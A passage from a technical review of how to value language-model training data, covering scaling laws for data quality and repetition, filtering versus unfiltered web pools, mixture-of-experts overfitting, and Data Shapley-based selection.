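The law works well for the two smaller datasets but greatly underestimates the harm at 10 billion tokens. A curve fitted to the three clean results implies that the damaged dataset was worth about half as many clean tokens at the two smaller sizes, but only about a third as many at the largest. The last figure is rough because the curve is fitted to only three points. Still, the law's error at 10 billion tokens is much larger than the difference between repeated runs at that size, which was less than 0.01.

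### Laws for quality and repetition together

Developers often have to choose between repeating their best data and adding worse data. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, fitted a law for this choice. They used automatic classifiers to rank web documents by quality and divided them into six bands, starting with the top 5% and the next 15%. The law adds up the information that a model gains from each band *d*:

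info = log K · Σ f_d·M_d·(1 − e^(−λ·r_d/log K))

*K* is the number of tokens seen, *M_d* is the number of distinct tokens from the band, and *r_d* is how many times each appears. The factor λ grows with the model's size, so the benefit of repeating a text runs out sooner for larger models. The density *f_d* is the information per token, and in the fitted law a token from the second band carries about 40% as much information as one from the top band, and a token from the third band about 16%. The loss is a power law in the total information.

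Liu and colleagues fitted the law to 27 runs of models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. It then predicted the loss for new mixtures and for models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%. The law was less good at telling mixtures apart. For 25 new mixtures at a single model size, the correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.76, so the predictions explain about 58% of the variation in actual loss.

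Under the law, different buyers of the same 500 billion tokens should use different mixtures. A model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens should take 76% of them from the top band, repeating each about 9 times. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens should take only 40% from the top band, which would still mean repeating each about 16 times.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, consider a developer who wants good results on one kind of text, such as German, but has little of it and fills the rest of the training run with plentiful English. In more than 2,000 runs, the best number of passes over the scarce text reached 15 to 20, far more than the four or so that developers consider safe when they repeat everything. The supply of fresh English appears to delay overfitting. Their law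 for a model of fixed size is

D_eff = (1 − h)·D_total + τ·D_T

L = E + A/D_eff^α + c·h

Here *h* is the share of training spent on the scarce text, and *D_T* is the amount of scarce text, discounted for repetition in a similar way to the 2023 discount. The factor τ is how much a scarce token is worth relative to a plentiful one, measured by the loss on the scarce kind of text. Even with these corrections, Sedova and colleagues needed the extra term *c·h*, so effective tokens alone do not determine the loss.

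They fitted this law and some simpler ones to the first half of each training run and used them to predict the second half. The table shows how much of the variation in loss each law explained, with more weight on runs that repeated the scarce text heavily. A perfect law scores 1, and a negative score means the law predicted worse than always guessing the average loss.

| Law | German | Mathematics | High-quality web text | Wikipedia and scientific papers |
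|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture law | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Same law, counting repeats as fresh | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| One discounted total for all tokens | −40.7 | −0.49 | −2.19 | −1.16 |

Treating all tokens as interchangeable failed in every case. The mixture law was less accurate at predicting results for a model larger than any used to fit it, scoring 0.65 for German and 0.73 for mathematics. A developer who used it to choose how much scarce text to include would typically have wasted about a quarter of the training tokens, compared with the best mixture. The waste was 88% when the law treated repeated text as fresh.

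In one experiment, the highest-ranked documents produced a worse model than a larger set of lower-ranked ones. Sedova and colleagues ranked web documents with the classifier behind DCLM-Baseline and used different bands as the scarce text. After 30 billion training tokens, the best loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the documents between the 90th and 99th percentiles. (The paper also describes this second band as the top 10%, so it may have included the best documents.) The test should have favoured the top 1%, because it used the same text that the classifier was trained on as examples of good documents. But the top 1% contained only 26 million tokens, so the model had to repeat it far more. With less than about 5 billion training tokens, a narrower band, from the 95th to the 99th percentile, did best.

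### Measuring quality before training

These laws mostly derive a dataset's quality from training results, which come too late for a buyer. Subramanyam and colleagues knew *Q* in advance only because they had damaged the data themselves. They assigned ordinary C4 a *Q* of 1. The share of damaged texts doesn't distinguish C4 from DCLM-Baseline, since neither has had random words inserted. Yet models trained on the two perform very differently. For real corpora, they suggest scoring a dataset's flaws against a trusted sample, choosing a weight for each flaw and checking the result on a small validation set. A developer would still have to train models to fit β and γ.

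InfoLaw comes closer, because its classifiers rank documents before any training. But a ranking doesn't show how many tokens from the second band are worth one from the first. Liu and colleagues obtained that figure by choosing the densities that best reproduced the ranking of their 27 runs. Someone with the same classifiers and similar web text could perhaps reuse the densities, though this would need testing. For a new kind of data, the buyer would need a sample and enough compute for a set of small runs.

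The number also depends on the test. When Subramanyam and colleagues tested their language models on another collection of text, a dataset with half its texts damaged was worth 55% of its token count instead of 50%. That difference is small enough for a rough appraisal. But random words are harmful for almost any purpose, so this kind of damage is unusually likely to affect different tests similarly. The street-tree photographs are a harder case, because no single *Q* could suit buyers in both Surrey and Los Angeles.

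There is less evidence about how *Q* varies between models. Subramanyam and colleagues used one model size for each task, so their claim that better data can make up for a smaller model comes from the formula, not an experiment. The estimate of γ changed with the learning rate, from about 0.39 at two ordinary rates to 0.18 at a very high one and 0.04 at a very low one.

### Exponent, coefficient or floor

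One number can describe the relative quality of two datasets if their scaling laws share the exponent β and differ only in the coefficient *B*, because a token from one is then always worth the same number of tokens from the other.

If two corpora have different scaling exponents, the relative value of their tokens changes with the amount of data. Suppose the corpora are equally good at a billion tokens, but the first has an exponent of 0.30 and the second 0.36. A trillion tokens of the second are then worth about four trillion of the first. Their ranking also depends on size, because the first corpus is better below a billion tokens.

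Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that loss falls with the cube root of the training data whatever the text, and that the choice of text mainly affects the coefficients. They attribute this common exponent to softmax, the function that language models use to turn scores into probabilities, which makes learning slow down in a characteristic way as predictions become confident. The original and revised values of β from Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of one third. Liu and Gore also fitted the law to other published families of models, but they call the idea a hypothesis that needs more testing. Good fits to a few corpora can't show that every corpus has the same exponent.

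The more common view is that the exponent comes from the data. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives it from how quickly the frequency of patterns falls with their rank, counting from the most common. If frequency is proportional to rank raised to the power −α, the predicted exponent is (α − 1)/α, which agrees with Hutter's model of a learner that memorises. For α between 1.3 and 2.1, the predictions ran from 0.231 to 0.524 and the measured exponents from 0.240 to 0.550. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) instead calculates the exponent from how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows and how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with distance. If that method works for many corpora, a buyer could estimate part of a dataset's value from its text.

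Other results count against a universal exponent. Goyal and colleagues found different exponents for image-caption pairs of different quality. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fits a law in which the exponent varies smoothly with model size, so the same data could have different exponents for two buyers if they train models of different sizes.

The results for the damaged C4 texts suggest that bad data can also raise the floor, *E*. If the damage affected only the coefficient, the extra loss should have fallen by about 60% with each tenfold increase in data. It fell by 57% from 100 million to 1 billion tokens, but by only 32% from 1 billion to 10 billion. A model trained on texts full of random words may learn to reserve some probability for random words, which would make it less accurate on clean text however much data it trains on. An effective token count can't represent a higher floor, because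 even an unlimited supply of the damaged text would not match a large enough finite amount of clean text.

### An experiment to test the repair

A convincing test would begin with perhaps twenty corpora of different kinds. Researchers would compute and publish a quality score for each corpus before training any models. They would then train models of several sizes on nested random samples of each corpus, from 1 billion to 100 billion distinct tokens, for 1, 4 and 16 epochs. Using half of the corpora, they would fit three versions of the scaling law, one in which quality changes only the coefficient, one in which it also changes the exponent and one in which it also changes the floor. They would then use each version and the published scores to predict the losses for the remaining corpora on at least two quite different tests.

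If the first version predicted those losses as well as the others did, with the same scores for every model and test, developers could appraise data in effective tokens. If it did so only after being refitted for each test or model size, effective tokens would still help a developer plan a particular run, but a seller could not use them to set one price for everyone. If corpora differed in their exponents or floors, an appraisal would have to give a curve of expected loss against the amount of data.

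## Do differences between datasets survive large compute budgets?

Goyal and colleagues found that the best filter for image-caption pairs becomes looser as the training budget grows. With a large enough budget, it might be best not to filter at all, and a developer could go back to valuing text by its token count. Experiments with language models partly support this idea. Filtered text can stop outperforming the larger pool it came from, but in the experiments so far, better data have continued to outperform an equal amount of worse data.

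### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ask how good a model a dataset can produce if compute is no object. They measure a dataset *D* by its best achievable loss:

L\*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(D, M, N)

Here *M* is the number of parameters, *N* is the number of training steps and ℓ is the test loss. In practice, they increased *M* and *N* until the loss levelled off or they ran out of compute. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that methods built on human insight tend to do worse than simpler ones that make better use of growing compute.

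Mohri and colleagues took their data from DCLM-Pool, the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text used to build DCLM-Baseline. They could not train on all of it, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and treated each sample as a small pool. They ran standard filters on the smallest sample, which kept the sizes of the filtered and unfiltered sets in realistic proportion.

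| Filter | Documents it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left from 670 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Those with at least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Those without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Those that a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Those that pass the three filters above and some similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
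| DCLM-Baseline | The best-scoring RefinedWeb documents, without duplicates | 2.1% | 14 million |

The experiments covered models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, with the number of steps and the weight decay tuned for each. On the 670-million-token pool, the unfiltered text was the worst of the six datasets at small compute budgets, but every model with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with it than with any of the five filtered sets. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on the whole pool.

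The pool took the lead only when the model was large enough, and it did so earlier as models grew. A model with 15 million parameters, trained on the pool for up to 100 billion tokens (about 150 passes), showed no sign of overtaking the same model trained on the output of any of the four looser filters.

Filtered text should have had an advantage on these tests, which makes the result more convincing. Mohri and colleagues averaged the loss over three collections: the English part of C4, the educational web pages of FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, a collection of educational text written by a language model. None of these resembles raw Common Crawl. The English filter discards more than 70% of the pool, yet large models predicted English better when they also trained on the discarded text. Scores on three easy question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same trends.

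Fourteen million tokens of DCLM-Baseline may be far too few for a model with a billion parameters, so Mohri and colleagues also tried 100 million, about seven times as many as the small pool could supply. With a large enough model and enough training, the pool and the looser filters still outperformed DCLM-Baseline.

Earlier, *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* reported that aggressive filtering of Common Crawl made a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. The paper's explanation was that a quality score is only a proxy, and selecting very strongly for a proxy can harm what developers care about. Mohri and colleagues' result doesn't depend on a faulty score, because even a good filter leaves a large model with less data to learn from.

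### Larger pools need much more training

A larger pool has a larger filtered subset, which a model takes longer to exhaust. Mohri and colleagues measured this delay by comparing pools of different sizes with their RefinedWeb subsets. For each model, they looked for the shortest training run on the pool that beat the best RefinedWeb run of any length. The table gives approximate results for the billion-parameter model, with compute calculated as the usual 6 × parameters × tokens.

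| Pool | Passes before the pool wins | Tokens processed | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |

A pool 15 times as large required about 150 times as much compute. A larger model can reach the crossover in fewer passes, while a model that is too small may never reach it. With 80 million parameters, the unfiltered text performed better on the smallest pool but not on the largest. Very long runs didn't help, because the loss could start to rise after about a hundred passes, even with tuned weight decay.

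Sedova and colleagues saw a similar delay when they mixed scarce, high-quality text with ordinary web text. With their smallest pools, a broader quality band overtook a narrower one after about 5 billion training tokens. With pools five times as large, it took about 14 billion. With pools ten times as large, the narrower band still led at 30 billion, when the experiment ended.

To predict when the full pool of 240 trillion tokens would beat its RefinedWeb subset, Mohri and colleagues extended the trend twice, once assuming that developers train on 600 tokens per parameter and once assuming that they make four passes over the pool. Both extrapolations put the crossover near 10³⁰ operations. They estimate that the largest training runs so far used about 5 × 10²⁶, one two-thousandth of that, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

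The two projections agree on compute but imply very different model sizes. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on 10,000 trillion tokens, or about 42 passes over the pool. With four passes, the same compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

The projection extrapolates far beyond the data, since the full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest one tested. Each trend line fits its points with an R² above 0.99, but it has at most five points, one for each model size. Some of the underlying crossovers were themselves extrapolated from runs that stopped too early. The projection also covers only RefinedWeb, so it does not show when the pool would overtake DCLM-Baseline, the strictest of the five filters. It could easily be off by a factor of ten or more in either direction. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering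 to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck, and by these figures it is the bottleneck for every developer today.

Duplicates also make it harder to predict when the crossover will happen. A large random sample of the web is more likely than a small one to contain two copies of the same page. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a version of DCLM-Baseline built from a small part of the crawl and 83% of one built from 20 times as many files. RefinedWeb had fewer, but their share also grew with size. The full datasets therefore contain much less distinct text than their token counts suggest. This could bring the crossover forward or delay it, depending on which dataset has more of its text duplicated.

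### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of deliberately worthless text to the 670-million-token pool. They made the first by inventing 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and stringing them together at random. They made the second by shuffling the words within each of a set of new Common Crawl documents, which destroyed the grammar but kept each document's vocabulary. The most extreme test used eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

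The smallest models did worse with any amount of either kind. For models with 330 million parameters, however, almost every dataset with shuffled text gave a lower loss than the pool alone after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception was the dataset with eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, which was still improving when training stopped at 100 billion tokens. A shuffled page about France still mentions Paris, so a large model can learn that the two are connected.

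Random strings contain no such information, and most of the datasets that included them came close to the pool's performance without beating it. The gap kept shrinking as models grew. Adding 20% random text even lowered the loss slightly, perhaps because it discouraged memorisation.

This seems to conflict with the experiments of Subramanyam and colleagues, in which random words did lasting damage. They replaced half the words in some of the training texts with random ones, which left fewer good texts, while Mohri and colleagues added whole junk documents and removed nothing. A model can learn to recognise a junk document from its first few words and adjust its predictions, but it can't tell which word in an otherwise normal sentence will be random.

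Results on the first token of a document give some evidence for this explanation. Before reading anything, a model can't know whether the words to come are in order. When Mohri and colleagues measured the loss on the first token alone, the model trained with shuffled text no longer had an advantage over the one trained on the ordinary pool. This matters little in practice, since most uses of a language model involve more than one token.

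### How a large model could keep bad text apart

A simple mathematical model suggests why capacity matters. Suppose the training data come from *k* tasks, some useful and some junk, and the inputs of different tasks never overlap. In each task, the output *Y* is a simple linear function of the input *X* plus random noise ξ. The learner has to handle all the tasks with a single matrix *UV*ᵀ of rank *r*, which means that it can represent at most *r* independent patterns. Mohri and colleagues prove that its lowest possible error is

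min E‖Y − UVᵀX‖² = Σ_{j>r} σⱼ² + E‖ξ‖²

The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the strength of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. The learner captures only the strongest *r* patterns. If *r* is at least as large as the number of patterns, it captures them all and only the noise remains.

A pattern's strength depends partly on how common its task is. Suppose a useful task supplies 20% of the examples and a junk task supplies the other 80%. The tasks have unrelated outputs, and their patterns differ in strength only because one task is more common. A learner of rank 1 can represent only one pattern, so it learns the junk task. Filtering out the junk lets it learn the useful task instead. A learner of rank 2 learns both tasks with or without the filter, so it gains nothing from filtering.

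The theorem explains why junk might not harm a large model, but not why shuffled documents help, because it assumes an unlimited supply of examples. It also assumes that the input alone identifies an example's task. Bad data do more harm when the same input comes with conflicting answers.

Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to do this kind of harm. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital, whatever its size. A second piece of theory treats a model's prediction as a vote among similar training examples. If a share *p* of those votes is correct, and a filter keeps a fraction *c* of the correct examples and *w* of the wrong ones, then the filter lowers the loss by

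−log(p + (1 − p)·w/c)

When *p* is 0.9, even a perfect filter, which keeps no wrong examples, lowers the loss by only 0.11, compared with 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. A filter that keeps 2% of the correct examples and 4% of the wrong ones raises the loss by 0.10 when *p* is 0.9. Very strict filters are risky because they can discard almost everything relevant to a rare question, including the correct answers.

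To estimate how common false statements are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents related to questions from the MMLU exam and had a language model judge them. For astronomy, an average of 2.0 documents supported the correct answer, 0.14 contradicted it, and nearly 28 did neither. Supporting documents also outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one in the other three subjects reported, which were world religions, college biology and medical genetics. These subjects attract less deliberate falsehood than vaccines or elections, so the ratios could be much lower elsewhere.

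### Repeating filtered text instead

Filtering leaves a developer with less text, but repeating that text can make up some of the shortfall. DCLM-Baseline keeps only the best-scoring tenth of RefinedWeb. Fang and colleagues tested whether ten passes over DCLM-Baseline could match one pass over RefinedWeb, with both runs processing the same number of tokens.

The answer depended on how strong the weight decay was. The table gives scores on the 22 tasks from *DataComp-LM* for models with 12.6 billion parameters that processed 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline.

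| Passes | Distinct tokens | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With the usual weight decay, training for ten passes instead of one lowered performance by 6.1 points. Doubling the weight decay recovered 3.4 of those points. With the doubled weight decay, ten passes over the filtered text outperformed one pass over RefinedWeb at every compute budget that Fang and colleagues tried, and the lead was larger on MMLU.

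DCLM-Baseline, RefinedWeb and C4 lost value at similar rates when repeated, so the filtered text did better because it started with more value. Its advantage also lasted longer when a model trained on more tokens per parameter.

Repeating every document equally is a crude way to use a filtered dataset. Fang and colleagues also varied the number of copies of each document according to its quality score. From 280 billion tokens with many duplicates, they built several training sets of 138 billion tokens. A random selection that kept the duplicates scored 34.1, a selection of the best documents with limited repetition scored 40.4, and a set with up to five copies of the best documents and fewer of the rest scored 41.2. The difference between the last two is small and comes from single runs, but the method makes it possible to repeat the best documents and still include some worse ones.

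Fang and colleagues expect that when data are much scarcer than compute, the filtered text will lose its lead, and a few passes over RefinedWeb will beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline. Mohri and colleagues tested training with plentiful compute and scarce text.

### Mixture-of-experts models overfit sooner

All these experiments used dense models, which apply every parameter to every token. Many recent language models use a mixture-of-experts design. A component called a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts, so the model can have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how repeated text affects these models.

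In one experiment, the total number of training tokens stayed fixed while the number of distinct tokens was reduced, so each token appeared more often. Dense models with about 80 million parameters got only a little worse with up to eight passes over the data, while mixture-of-experts models that used as many parameters per token began to get worse at four. With no repetition, one mixture-of-experts model had an average loss of 4.46, against 4.81 for the dense model. With 32 passes, the mixture-of-experts model had the higher loss, at 6.32 against 5.48. The harm from repetition depended mainly on a model's total number of parameters, including those not used for a given token.

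The router may be part of the reason. Its assignment of tokens to experts settled early in training, so each expert kept training on the same small share of a small dataset. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training, greatly reduced the damage, but no method fully made up for the lack of distinct text. Weight decay made no measurable difference here, although it helped in Fang and colleagues' experiments.

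Jha and colleagues then compared filtered and unfiltered text. At equal repetition, a higher share of DCLM-Baseline, the filtered text, always gave a lower loss. But the filter keeps only about one token in 40, so they also compared 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline with a single pass over unfiltered text, and the unfiltered text did better. They think a moderate filter with moderate repetition would probably beat both.

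This comparison put the filtered text at a disadvantage because it used neither dropout nor a higher weight decay, and either might have reduced the harm from 32 passes. The models were also tiny. Still, the result agrees with what Mohri and colleagues found.

The studies fit together better when one compares the number of distinct tokens available for each parameter.

| Comparison | Parameters | Filtered tokens per parameter | Tokens per parameter in the larger set | Winner |
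|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues: DCLM-Baseline (10 passes) or RefinedWeb (1 pass) | 12.6 billion | 2.0 | 20 | DCLM-Baseline |
| Mohri and colleagues: RefinedWeb or the 10-billion-token pool | 1 billion | 1.3 | 10 | Pool, after about 10 passes |
| Jha and colleagues: DCLM-Baseline (32 passes) or unfiltered text (1 pass) | 80 million | 0.6 | 20 | Unfiltered text |
| Mohri and colleagues: RefinedWeb or the 670-million-token pool | 1 billion | 0.09 | 0.7 | Pool, after about 1 pass |

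The filtered text came out ahead of the pool only where it was most plentiful relative to the model. In the second row it was nearly as plentiful, and the pool overtook it only after a long training run. There are only four comparisons, and they also differ in their filters and tests, so this pattern needs checking before it can be treated as a rule. For example, Fang and colleagues scored answers to questions, while the other two studies relied mainly on loss.

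Mixture-of-experts models could move the projected crossover in either direction. They get less from heavily repeated filtered text, which favours the pool. But one version of the projection also requires 42 passes over the pool, and a mixture-of-experts model might overfit long before that. Mohri and colleagues list mixture-of-experts models as an open question, along with synthetic data and fine-tuning after pretraining.

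They also left out the common practice of saving the best text for the end of training. Fang and colleagues found little benefit from one such schedule. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 when DCLM-Baseline made up the last tenth of its training and 41.3 when the same amount was mixed in throughout.

### Why the large, poor ImageNet sets never caught up

On ImageNet, Bilmes and colleagues found that good subsets with 5% of the photographs beat poor subsets with 20% at every compute budget they tested. They cite the work of Mohri and colleagues and suggest that it is incomplete, but the two studies compared different kinds of dataset.

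In the text study, the comparison is nested, because the filtered set *F* lies inside the pool *P*. Choosing the pool means keeping everything in *F* and adding to it. An ideal learner, free to ignore any document, could never do worse with the pool, because it could always ignore everything outside *F*:

L\*(P) ≤ L\*(F)

Real training doesn't allow this freedom, but a large model that keeps junk apart from useful text comes close to it. In the ImageNet comparison, the large poor subset doesn't contain the small good one, so choosing it means giving up the good photographs. Similarly, in the pool of accordions and owls, {a1, b1} is nested in the set of all six photographs but not in {a1, a2, a3}. A model trained on the three accordions gets no examples of owls, however much compute is used.

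More compute can also reverse the ranking between an image dataset and a subset of it. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) trained image models without labels on random subsets of several collections. Half of ImageNet gave a result 0.93 percentage points better than all of it after 20 million image presentations, but 4.65 points worse after 100 million. The half was a random sample, so better photographs don't explain its early lead. The reversal isn't universal, since small subsets of some other collections remained competitive at much larger budgets.

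A larger dataset can also produce a worse model even when it contains all of the smaller one. The street-tree collection included all the Surrey photographs, yet a model trained on the whole collection did far worse in Surrey than one trained on the local photographs alone. This could happen if trees that look alike are usually one genus in Surrey and another elsewhere, because the extra photographs would then have conflicting labels. Hulkund and colleagues didn't test whether a larger model would close the gap.

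A larger unfiltered set can give better results even when it doesn't contain the filtered documents. It did so in Mohri and colleagues' extra test, where most of the 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens came from outside their small pool, and for Jha and colleagues, who drew their filtered and unfiltered texts separately, with practically no overlap. A random sample of the web includes some documents of every common kind, including good ones, whereas the poor ImageNet subsets were deliberately unrepresentative.

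The studies also differ in model size. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text performed better only after they enlarged their models, whereas Bilmes and colleagues used the same small ResNet-18 throughout. Training that network longer would probably not have let the poor subsets catch up, because the accuracy they produced eventually fell as the budget grew, while the good subsets were still improving at the largest budget. A much bigger network might make better use of the unusual photographs, but nobody has tried one on these subsets.

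Some photographs in the poor subsets are mislabelled, which could also matter, because Mohri and colleagues expect conflicting answers of this kind to hurt models of any size. Web text has no labels, and false statements, the closest equivalent to wrong labels, seem to be rare in it.

Sedova and colleagues ran the closest text equivalent of the ImageNet experiment. They cut four sets of documents, ranging from the top 1% to the top 20% by quality score, to about 135 million tokens each. With size and repetition equal, the stricter selections gave a lower loss at every point in a run of 10 billion tokens. The test favoured high-scoring documents, as in their other comparisons of quality bands, and the models were small, with less than a billion parameters. Even so, quality differences between sets of the same size lasted throughout training, as they did for images.

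### Separating the possible causes

Nobody has yet grown the model while comparing a small good dataset with a large poor one that excludes it. Three training sets from a single pool of web text would be enough to begin:

- *G*, a good set of 100 million tokens
- *B*, a poor set of 400 million tokens that contains none of the documents in *G* and few that resemble them
- *G* and *B* combined

Researchers would train models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on each dataset for one to a hundred passes, tuning weight decay and dropout every time. If the combined set overtook *G* but *B* never did, containment would explain why the two studies disagree. If *B* also overtook *G*, quantity could make up for poor composition in a large enough model, and the ImageNet result might reflect a network that was too small. If even the combined set stayed behind *G*, the documents in *B* would be doing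 harm that extra capacity can't undo.

The ratio of sizes should also vary, since *B* might do worse than *G* when it is four times as large but better when it is forty times as large. A parallel experiment on ImageNet would train a range of larger networks on the existing good and poor subsets, once with the original labels and once with corrected ones. Mohri and colleagues' experiments took a little over 20,000 hours in total on high-end graphics processors, so a large laboratory could easily run a study of this size.

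For someone buying data, the answer would matter more than the crossover at 10³⁰ operations. A developer filtering its own crawl can loosen the filter as its budget grows, and the larger dataset will still contain the smaller one. But when a buyer chooses between two sellers, the larger dataset usually doesn't include the smaller one.

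## Can a cheap measurement appraise data better than a count?

Counting tokens takes little computation, so a replacement has to predict the value of the data enough better to justify the extra computation. Facility location predicted accuracy well on ImageNet but requires a very large number of comparisons, and the Vendi score stopped predicting accuracy once subsets became very diverse. Two other kinds of measurement are more widely used: Data Shapley, which assigns a value to each example, and quality classifiers, which score each document.

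### How Data Shapley divides the credit

Data Shapley borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The players are training examples, a coalition is any subset *S* of them, and *v(S)* is the value of training on that subset, usually accuracy on a validation set. In a set of *n* examples, the Shapley value of example *i* is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

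The sum runs over every coalition *S* that doesn't contain *i*, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such coalitions of the same size as *S*. The formula averages what *i* adds to coalitions of each size, then averages over the sizes. Adding the examples one at a time and averaging what *i* adds over all possible orders gives the same result.

Suppose a set contains two identical examples, A and A′, and a different one, B. Training on A, A′, or both gives an accuracy of 0.8. Training on B alone gives 0.3, and adding one or both duplicates to B raises it to 0.95.

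| Order of arrival | Gain from A | Gain from A′ | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′, B | 0.80 | 0 | 0.15 |
| A, B, A′ | 0.80 | 0 | 0.15 |
| A′, A, B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| A′, B, A | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| B, A, A′ | 0.65 | 0 | 0.30 |
| B, A′, A | 0 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.20 |

Someone who can keep only two examples and picks the two with the highest values will keep the duplicates and get an accuracy of 0.8, whereas A and B would give 0.95. The values are a fair way to pay three owners who have already pooled their data, since neither duplicate deserves more than the other. But each value is an average over all coalitions, and someone who already has A needs to know only what the next example adds to A.

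The three values add up to 0.95, the accuracy from training on the whole dataset. A single training run gives the same total, so Data Shapley saves no work in appraising a whole dataset. It may instead be useful for choosing which part of a dataset to buy or train on.

### When the values are no better than guessing

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that, without assumptions about *v*, no rule for choosing the better of two subsets from Shapley values alone can guarantee better results than a coin toss, because the values discard too much information. A set of 20 examples has more than a million subsets, each with its own accuracy. Data Shapley reduces these accuracies to 20 numbers, so very different patterns of accuracy can produce the same values.

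One example has three data owners and a validation set that covers three kinds of case equally. In the first scenario, each owner has data on a different kind, so any two owners together give an accuracy of two thirds. In the second, owners 1 and 2 have data on the same two kinds, and owner 3 has data on the third. Owners 1 and 2 together still give two thirds, but owners 1 and 3 give perfect accuracy. Every owner has a Shapley value of one third in both scenarios, so the values can't show whether owner 3 is a better partner for owner 1 than owner 2 is.

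The theorem covers every conceivable *v*, and real learning algorithms are less arbitrary than that. Wang and colleagues also prove that choosing the examples with the highest values is optimal whenever

v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

where the sum is over the examples in *S*, each *wᵢ* is a fixed weight, and *f* is an increasing function. The usual scaling law has this form, with the same weight for every example, so under that law all examples have the same Shapley value. The duplicates do not fit it. A is better than B on its own, so A and A′ must have larger weights than B. Adding A′ to A would then have to help at least as much as adding B, and it doesn't.

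Data Shapley is more useful for choosing data when some of the data is bad. If replacing a mislabelled example with a clean one never lowers accuracy, Data Shapley ranks every clean example at least as high as every mislabelled one. In experiments with logistic regression, Wang and colleagues flipped some labels and compared the subsets Data Shapley chose with 50,000 random subsets of each size. When many labels were wrong, Data Shapley's subsets did about as well as the best random ones, or better. When the labels were clean, its subsets did about as well as the average random subset and much worse than the best one. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same validation set they had used to compute the values, which should have favoured Data Shapley.

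Each set of values came from 40,000 measurements of *v*, which normally means 40,000 training runs. That is feasible for a logistic regression on a small dataset. To be useful for finding wrong labels in a large dataset, the method has to offer some advantage over checking a sample by hand.

### A value for every test question

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, trace the problem to two causes. A single number per example doesn't show what the example is good for, and adding the numbers doesn't account for overlap between examples. Their method, NASH, computes a separate Shapley value for each validation question, then combines the values so that repeated contributions to the same question count for progressively less.

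To illustrate with the duplicates, suppose the validation set has 100 questions, and a model answers a question correctly if its training set contains an example that covers it. The accuracies above then imply the following values.

| Questions covered by | Number of questions | Value of A | Value of A′ | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ only | 65 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| All three examples | 15 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
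| B only | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None of them | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging over the 100 questions gives back 0.375, 0.375 and 0.2. But the detailed values show that A and A′ are good for the same questions and that B is the only source for 15 others. NASH chooses the set *M* that maximises

Σ −exp(−λ·û_v(M))

where the sum is over the validation questions, *û_v(M)* is the total value of the chosen examples for question *v*, and λ sets how quickly the credit for a question runs out. Adding 1 to each term makes the numbers easier to read and doesn't affect the choice. With λ = 5, A scores 71.8 on its own and B scores 27.1, so a greedy procedure takes A first. Adding A′ would raise the score to 79.0 and adding B would raise it to 89.0, so it takes B next. If λ were below about 2.4, it would have taken the duplicate.

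Computing a separate value for each question requires no more training runs, because each run already produces an answer to every question. The method assumes that, for a given question, a training example either never hurts or never helps. Tian and colleagues checked this on one dataset and found that, for each training example, at most about 0.2% of the sampled cases were exceptions.

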